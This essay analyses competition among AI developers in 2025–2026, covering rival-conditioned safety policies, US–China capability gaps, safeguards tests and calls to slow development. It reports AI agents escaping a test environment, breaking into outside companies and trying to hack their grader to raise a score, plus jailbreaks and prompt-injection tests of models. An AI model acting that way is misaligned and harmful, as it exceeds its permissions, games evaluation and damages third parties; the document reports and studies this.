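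Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of a security company, told the Times that OpenAI's security was typical of a laboratory that had grown enormously in four years and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its infrastructure. Of these two explanations, fast growth may weaken security even at a company with no rivals, because the company hires people and builds systems faster than it can organize them.

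OpenAI's security problems also seem to predate the race that ChatGPT started. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT came out, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). But Google, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed that their own models had escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, so OpenAI's own habits can't be the whole explanation. The companies may all face the same competitive pressure or the same hard technical problem.

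Former employees tend to blame the pace. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases, left in 2026. He wrote that OpenAI was jumping from one launch to the next without becoming as careful as he thought necessary (新京报, *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足*, 2026). The same article describes an Anthropic researcher who had just announced their resignation and said the contest for technical leadership was overriding safety at Anthropic and its competitors. Both had seen the work from the inside, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of the staff.

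A rush to meet a release date doesn't prove that a race caused it, because a company without close rivals also loses money by waiting. To separate the effect of rivals from that of ordinary commercial pressure, researchers would need to compare similar releases under strong and weak competition, as Hill and Stein did with structural biologists. Nobody has done this for AI companies. The evidence does show that commercial deadlines took priority over some safety work, and several insiders attribute this to rivals. We don't know how much more careful OpenAI would have been without those rivals.

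### How safety rules came to depend on rivals

The effect of competition is easier to see in the companies' written rules, several of which now mention rivals explicitly.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, used "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a particular way, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

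Even this version had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI might help stop. The second version, in October 2024, required much less. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

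Other companies adopted similar provisions:

- **Google DeepMind** wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own rules "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Its next version also allowed it to consider how much risk a model would add to that from competitors' models.
- **OpenAI** wrote in April 2025 that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also stay more protective than the other developer.
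- **Meta** set its threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a danger that another company's model already posed might not count.

The argument for measuring risk this way is reasonable. If anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, a company that blocks the same instructions protects few people and loses customers. As Stelling and colleagues report, the Frontier Model Forum has also pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

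But the argument works only for some dangers, such as misuse, where a criminal needs just one model and will choose the least protected. It doesn't work for a company losing control of its own AI, because each unsafe system adds its own chance of disaster, even if a rival's system is already unsafe.

Relative standards can also weaken gradually. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself to be 10 percent riskier than the riskiest model already available because the increase seems small. After 12 releases, the risk has more than tripled. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer partly guards against this, provided OpenAI judges the other developer's safeguards correctly.

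### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause and turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. An executive told Time that it made no sense to keep one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

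Anthropic's longer explanation included reasons less related to rivals. The company had expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would be a clear event that could persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models came out before such studies were finished.

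Some of the safeguards were also beyond what any single company could do. The research organization RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

A company with no competitors would also face uncertain tests and impossible security, but it could wait until it had solved these problems. Competition made waiting expensive, so it is probably a large part of the explanation. Anthropic also has a motive to emphasize competition, since blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting that it doesn't want to lose revenue.

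Williams and Freund give another reason for the change. Under the old rules, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic kept its protections against chemical and biological weapons and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It also introduced Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

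Many people who follow AI safety closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that some of them had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

Williams and Freund were also critical at first, because they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a real pause would have been a large enough sacrifice to convince outsiders that the danger was serious, but a report admitting high risk and then defending the release won't have the same effect. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances.

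They nevertheless came to a more favorable view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the escape clause had made the promise conditional. If Anthropic had left the commitment in place and then used the clause, it would have been tempted to understate how much risk it was adding. They thought it better for the company to be honest about a promise it wouldn't keep.

This defense raises another problem. If the pause was never likely, Anthropic had a reputation for more than two years that it hadn't fully earned. Williams and Freund themselves write that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and didn't correct it. Other companies and governments may therefore trust its next promise less, and cooperation depends partly on trust.

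Anthropic says that its earlier policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, which it began using in May 2025. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies built similar filters. The spread of these practices is some of the best evidence for a race to the top, although government pressure before and at the Seoul summit could explain part of it. Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied Anthropic's policy will now copy its retreat without adding the new reports.

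### Whether conditional promises help rivals cooperate

A conditional commitment is a safety promise that a company may relax if its rivals don't keep a similar one. In theory, it can sustain cooperation better than an unconditional promise.

If the companies play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier repeatedly, and A promises to hold back whatever happens, B does best by racing, and gets 4 points every round instead of 3. If A promises to hold back only as long as B does, B gets 4 points in the first round it races and 2 in each round after that. After three rounds, B has 8 points, one fewer than if it had held back throughout. The condition gives B a reason to be careful, as long as B expects the contest to continue and A can see what B is doing.

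Most of the companies' clauses let a company do less if others do less, but don't specify what a rival would gain by doing more. The company also decides for itself whether the condition applies. A rival that reads "we may adjust our requirements" can't predict what would trigger a change, so the clause gives it little reason to behave differently.

Anthropic's 2026 policy is more ambitious, because two of its three promises about competitors could raise its standards even when it isn't in the lead. In the first, if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay its own models until it does. In the second, if one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to catch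 up, but it won't necessarily delay its models. A race to the top under the second promise would therefore spread inexpensive precautions first.

However, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic has changed its starting point. It used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. Now it starts with more modest ones and strengthens them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted the new arrangement, each could wait for the others to strengthen their safeguards first, and all could keep their promises indefinitely while safety stayed low.

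The condition for moving together is also hard to meet, because it requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors. If there are five, and Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of getting good enough evidence about each, the condition is met only about a third of the time, even if all five are careful. A single competitor that is reckless or publishes nothing releases Anthropic from the promise. In this case, such a rival reduces the precautions a leading developer has committed to, rather than making its safety work more valuable.

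Better information about rivals would make such promises more useful. Tests like the 2025 exchange could supply some of it, especially if they covered unreleased models and included more than two companies. Anthropic's policy says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund think that, by this logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

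## 2025–2026: how close the rivals are and how careful they are

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSeek was close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with a fraction of the computing power. The release unsettled the stock market and weakened the belief that no Chinese company was close enough to matter. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects earlier predictions from people interested in AI risk, including one that China had "neither the resources nor any interest in competing" to build AGI. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, although some had expected any Chinese effort to be secret, like the Manhattan Project.

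In an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterward, Amodei said three to five US companies had been able to build models at or near the frontier, and now one Chinese company could too. He thought people were overreacting to R1's low cost, because the cost of reaching a given level of quality had been falling about fourfold a year and DeepSeek's costs fit that trend.

R1 also did better on benchmarks than in commercial use. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that companies made little use of it for paid work, whereas newer Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do such work.

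By 2026 many American officials and executives believed China was six to twelve months behind. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot announced in July, cast doubt on that estimate. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, on a popular leaderboard and cost 40 percent less. But a week later, British and American government testers found K3 far behind the best US models at hacking.

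### How people measure the lead

Most estimates take a rival's model and ask how long ago a leading model first did equally well.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He used the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, scored 337 on it. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. R1's lag at release was 130 days.

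Epoch AI uses its own *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The US government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), runs the tests itself and uses a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

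CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50 percent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

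Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed and open models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The best closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones did. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they would take about 4.4 months to gain a lead of that size.

Some estimates cover only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested models on short tasks and simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index.

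| Who measured it | Models that were behind | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| UK AISI, hacking only | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
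| Barry, hacking only | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap between US and Chinese models depends partly on whether the test questions are public. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with US models that were two months old. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months, partly because it used unpublished tasks. On a public mathematics contest from 2024, GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96 percent. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro 44. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, and the older tests are now too easy to separate good models from excellent ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 on public ones. For the same reason, the 2.7 percent gap between top US and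 Chinese models in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity, is weak evidence of how they compare on harder work.

CAISI belongs to one of the governments in the race, so it might have a motive to find that China is behind. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and the British institute also found that Chinese models were several months behind at hacking.

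A lag depends on the day it is measured. It is shortest when the trailing developer releases a new model, and then it grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when its weights came out and 93 days on December 3, although neither model had changed. If Moonshot releases its next model about 100 days after K3.1 Pro, roughly the time between the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro, the lag will reach about 164 days before it falls again.

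All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022, and a similar delay today would make its lead look shorter than it is. A Chinese company could also be holding a model back, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the published one.

Comparing open with closed models isn't the same as comparing China with the United States. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The comparison would also leave out any closed Chinese model.

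Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with it, and beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). It did much worse on tasks that required many steps. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked models to turn known browser flaws into working attacks and to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps. The Decoder reported the exact scores on the browser test.

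| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for attacks on browser flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average number of network steps completed, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

In the browser test, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best US models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. For a danger that follows the weakest-link rule, a model that can do the damage at all is a threat, even if a better model can do it more reliably.

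The measurements put the best Chinese models about three to eight months behind the leaders in 2026, and probably further behind on long, difficult jobs. These figures measure how long ago the leaders were at the rivals' current level. Nobody can observe yet how long the rivals will take to reach the leaders' current level. That could take much longer in hacking, because in April 2026 the US models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps UK AISI had ever seen. The open models in UK AISI's comparison had only caught up with the models from before those jumps.

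The gap would also change if the leaders slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, copied outputs and espionage. If the second part is large, a slowdown by American developers would slow Chinese developers too.

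### How careful the rivals are

Amodei expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", in a passage Bauschard quotes. The evidence on Chinese companies partly supports him, but US companies have been less careful than he says.

Companies differ in their published safety frameworks, but the differences don't divide neatly by country. Three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had not published a framework by late 2025, but xAI, an American company, had weakened its framework. Anthropic's was the best, and it met only about a third of the standard set by Stelling and colleagues.

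Companies differ similarly in what they publish about tests for dangerous abilities. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with results for coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records that Z.ai reported nothing on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards or its resistance to attackers. Z.ai may have run such tests and kept the results private. Its revenue was also only $105 million in 2025, so it has much less to spend on precautions than OpenAI or Anthropic, and what looks like carelessness may be a lack of money.

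The best direct evidence is on resistance to misuse. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added a known jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack and mentioned no criminal aim. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, though much more often than the US models. The model seems to react more to stated bad intentions than to dangerous work, which may explain why another evaluation sounded harsher. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in its evaluation.

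GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. CAISI tried 31 published attacks, and none ever succeeded. CAISI also used an automated system to invent new attacks. GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack with these than other open-weight models, but easier than closed US models.

Other Chinese models had weaker protection. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but UK AISI got past the refusals by asking again. An earlier DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and scams, according to an article in Just Security that calls on the United States to "degrade China's AI developers".

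These comparisons have a built-in bias. CAISI tested the US models with their filters switched on, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without any extra filters the companies use on their own websites. This is a fair test of what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy, but not of the safeguards on Z.ai's own website.

Chinese developers can also make models refuse when the law requires it. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, hold companies responsible for illegal content, including political content, from their public services. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English. The weak protection against hacking and biological misuse therefore probably reflects priorities and law as much as skill, so pressure could change it.

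The leading US companies look better on these misuse tests but worse at controlling their own models, as the escapes from test environments showed. Disclosing these incidents counts in the companies' favor, since a company that hid them would appear to have a cleaner record. But these companies also have the most capable models, which makes each lapse more serious.

So "lower-integrity" is a reasonable description of how some Chinese companies handled hacking and biological misuse in mid-2026. The evidence doesn't justify applying the term to every Chinese developer or exempting every American one, and we can infer little from it about which companies would be more careful with a model powerful enough to escape permanently.

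### Moonshot trims its model's hacking ability

Moonshot changed its approach within three months of the tests on Kimi K3. On October 24, 2026, Beijing time, it said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Reuters).

Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It hoped to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws without harming its general programming ability. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters story, reports that in Moonshot's own test, a version without these measures scored 90.5 percent and the released version scored 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin,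 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent.

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so Moonshot still published a model much better at hacking than the one that had worried the government testers in July.

This kind of precaution suits open weights, because a user with the weights can remove a model's trained refusals fairly easily but has to retrain it to supply missing knowledge. It also made the model less useful to customers who use the same skills to defend their systems. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) points out that Moonshot described the measures in a launch post before anyone outside the company could check its numbers. Outsiders could check them once Moonshot released the weights on November 4.

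Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing open weights for a model better at hacking than any existing AI. This resembles the clauses in which Western companies measure their own risk against their competitors' models, and it has a similar weakness. The models best at hacking are closed US models with filters and monitoring, so a less capable open model could still give criminals hacking capabilities they couldn't get before.

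A week before the announcement, the Chinese government proposed export controls of its own. According to InternetUA, these would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious software, and restrict tools that find software flaws automatically. The government said such tools could threaten critical infrastructure and the defense industry. The proposal may have influenced Moonshot, or Moonshot and the government may both have been responding to the same rise in AI-assisted hacking.

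The case shows that a developer with weak safeguards in July could adopt a real, though modest, precaution by October. Nobody has shown that it copied this from a leading US company, so the case is better evidence that rivals can become more careful than that they do so by following a leader's example.

### Whether China is racing toward general AI

Some observers doubt that China is in this race at all. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means working hard to catch up in chip production, staying close behind on models, and expecting to win by applying AI in factories and infrastructure, where China is already strong. The German broadcaster DW similarly says Chinese companies have concentrated on open models built on "good enough" technology. This openness fits a fast-follow strategy, because a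 government that expected its best model to be a decisive weapon would have little reason to let companies give it away.

However, some Chinese companies plainly want more than useful applications. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal. When Kimi K3 appeared, its 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) made it by far the largest open-weight model. Predictions that China wouldn't compete also have a poor record, as DeepSeek's R1 showed.

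Chinese companies are short of chips, so their current behavior can't show whether they are following by choice. A company that had chosen to follow would behave much like one that lacked the chips to lead. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

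The companies' aims and the government's may also differ. If Chinese leaders mainly want economic growth, they gain little from reaching AGI first and might welcome slower progress at the frontier. But if AI begins to speed up its own development, following may stop working, because a gap of a few months could grow. *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an article published by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, makes this case, arguing that China's models caught up through clever engineering and copying, that both are now running into limits, and that China needs an independent research system in which AI helps to improve AI. If Beijing adopts that view, fear of falling behind could lead China to race for AGI rather than follow.

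Whether a rival is trying to finish first matters most for the replacement argument. If it isn't, a US company is unlikely to lose the race to it by spending a few months on safety. The rival can still cause harm by publishing a dangerous model while in second place.

### How a leader's capability reaches its rivals

Careless rivals often get part of their capability from careful developers. This happens in three main ways, and the leader can do something about each.

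A developer that releases **open weights** gives away the whole model and can't take it back. As UK AISI explains, the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards and run a private copy. Open models also have benefits, because users can keep data on their own machines, adapt the model and do safety research that requires the weights.

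If open models match the hacking ability of today's closed models in four to seven months, companies have about that long to use the closed models to find and repair flaws in their own software. A leading developer that gives defenders early access does more good when the developers behind it are less careful, but only if people install the repairs in time.

**Distillation** means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A company sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar replies. It never sees the weights, and it avoids much of the expense of discovering how to solve the problems. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude, Forkast reported. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so each account could pass for an ordinary busy customer's. The White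 House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable and of possessing restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder. Forkast reported that Moonshot hadn't responded to questions about distillation.

Distillation probably explains only part of Chinese progress. *America First*, an essay on slowing US development, concludes that Kimi K3 borrowed from US models, but also credits Chinese researchers with techniques that US companies now use. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much distillation and original research each contributed.

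It may also help explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at ordinary coding, as The Decoder suggests. Public versions of the US models block many requests for help with cyberattacks, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. If so, a leading developer's filters protect people from its rivals' models as well as its own.

Companies can look for distillation by checking for groups of accounts that behave alike, and some hide their models' written reasoning so that others can't train on it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that researchers might develop a statistical test for whether one model had learned from another. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation special attention because it matters a lot and seems easier to fix than the other ways China obtains US capability.

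**Theft** of the weights would give a rival the complete model at once, including versions the developer had judged too dangerous to release. Of the White House commitments, companies scored worst on protecting weights, and RAND had concluded that nobody could yet keep out the most capable governments.

Security is the clearest case of a precaution that becomes more valuable when rivals are careless. Suppose a leader's model would carry a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in the hands of a careless thief and 10 percent in the hands of a careful one, and neither could otherwise build anything similar. If better security cuts the chance of theft from 20 to 10 percent, it removes 4 percentage points of risk when the thief is careless and only 1 when the thief is careful. (The figures are again only illustrative.)

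Preventing theft helps less if the thief would soon have reached the same capability anyway. With rivals three to eight months behind, good security delays a thief by about that long, and by longer if the leader pulls further ahead. It does not reduce the risk from models that a careless rival builds entirely on its own.

### Chip export controls

A leader can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rivals down. Speeding up leaves less time for safety work, which is why Amodei preferred to limit China's supply of advanced chips, he told ChinaTalk. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe.

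The United States began restricting such chips in 2022, but the early rules covered only chips that combined high computing power with fast data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, which exchanged data more slowly, and sold it in China until the government tightened the rules in 2023. Amodei, relying on unconfirmed estimates from SemiAnalysis, said DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, including around 10,000 of the banned H100s. He didn't think controls could stop purchases on that scale, but he expected them to work better against an order for a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars and be hard to hide.

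Chinese companies could also rent chips located in other countries. Amodei was less worried about this in early 2025, because a government can cut off access to rented chips at any time, whereas a company that owns chips can keep using them to build new models. He still thought the United States would eventually have to stop such rentals, at least on a large scale.

Zhang's remark suggests that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese companies back, so controls could widen the lead. But the lead has not widened steadily since controls began in 2022. It has averaged about seven months since 2023, and several measurements in 2026 were shorter. The lead may have been even smaller without controls, but nobody can observe that. Controls also pushed Chinese companies to get more out of each chip, and the methods for doing so will still be useful if the shortage ends.

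Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China means another customer for its Chinese competitor Huawei. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but thought the important period would be over by 2030. The export controls therefore depend on a guess about when powerful AI will arrive. If it takes longer than he expects, the controls will have helped create a Chinese chip industry that they can no longer restrain.

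Controls could also make the race more bitter. Bauschard writes that a large American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed US companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Similarly, in a model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile state that is behind may gamble on dangerous technology.

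The 2013 race model gives a way to weigh the two effects. The leader's safety is D/e, its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the teams. Suppose controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the controls also raise enmity to 0.75, its safety stays at 0.4, and if enmity reaches 1, it falls to 0.3. Nobody can measure enmity on such a scale, but a government that wants controls to gain time for safety has a reason to limit enmity by keeping the controls narrow, explaining their purpose and continuing to talk to the other side.

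## September to December 2026: leading companies call for a slower pace

In January 2026, Amodei still thought slowing AI down was essentially impossible because dictatorships would carry on if democracies held back. In an essay on September 12, he asked the whole industry to slow down. He proposed pacing, which means raising AI capability more slowly than is possible, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) treated the essay as a change of direction for Anthropic.

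### What changed over the summer

AI had begun to speed up its own development. In June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, though that share is only a rough guide to how much faster research goes. Anthropic also called for a way to pause development worldwide, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described it as the first frontier developer to do so explicitly. OpenAI thought AI systems might be doing a significant part of its research by March 2028. It supported an international watchdog in June, while Gizmodo reported that it was also working toward an "automated AI researcher".

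On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a hacking test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists later cases involving a German software wiki, which OpenAI's agents took over as a message board, and a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organizations.

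In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing frontier development. The think tank IFP later put the number of signatures at over 1,300. The signers wanted these tools because each company and each country was under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

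The letter was partly a protest by staff against their employers, but company leaders supported it too. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. That could matter a great deal in an assurance game, where each company would hold back if its rivals did, because companies can now see that senior people at their rivals also want the option to hold back. Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the signatures alone wouldn't change any company's best choice.

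The pressure grew in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning about self-improving AI, as The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reported. A colleague still at Anthropic agreed with him. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) reported that security experts drew a narrower conclusion from the summer's known incidents, which they thought called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

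### The September essay

Amodei gave two main reasons for changing his mind. The first was AI's growing role in building its successors (recursive self-improvement), which he thought could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

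He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models at that time couldn't deceive people or act independently in any serious way, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behavior, and he believed that "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

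His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing access like that of an employee. The assessors check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge whether models behave as intended. They examine the training process as well as the finished model.
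2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators. They matter for the rest of the plan because a company that slows down can't easily prove it. Outsiders can see when a model is released, but not when training began or what the company is doing with an unreleased model. Amodei pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Unlike a bank, however, a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can end their access if it dislikes their findings.

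Puel thought Anthropic's step was modest, but called it the first time a developer had promised to act alone. Anthropic had also promised to act alone in 2023, when it said it would pause. That promise was in some ways more demanding, although it had an escape clause and the company had dropped it in February.

The endorsements came within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Musk, who hadn't joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was also in favor, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia had come out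 against a slowdown two days earlier. Nvidia has a commercial interest in a fast pace because it sells the chips that AI companies use for training.

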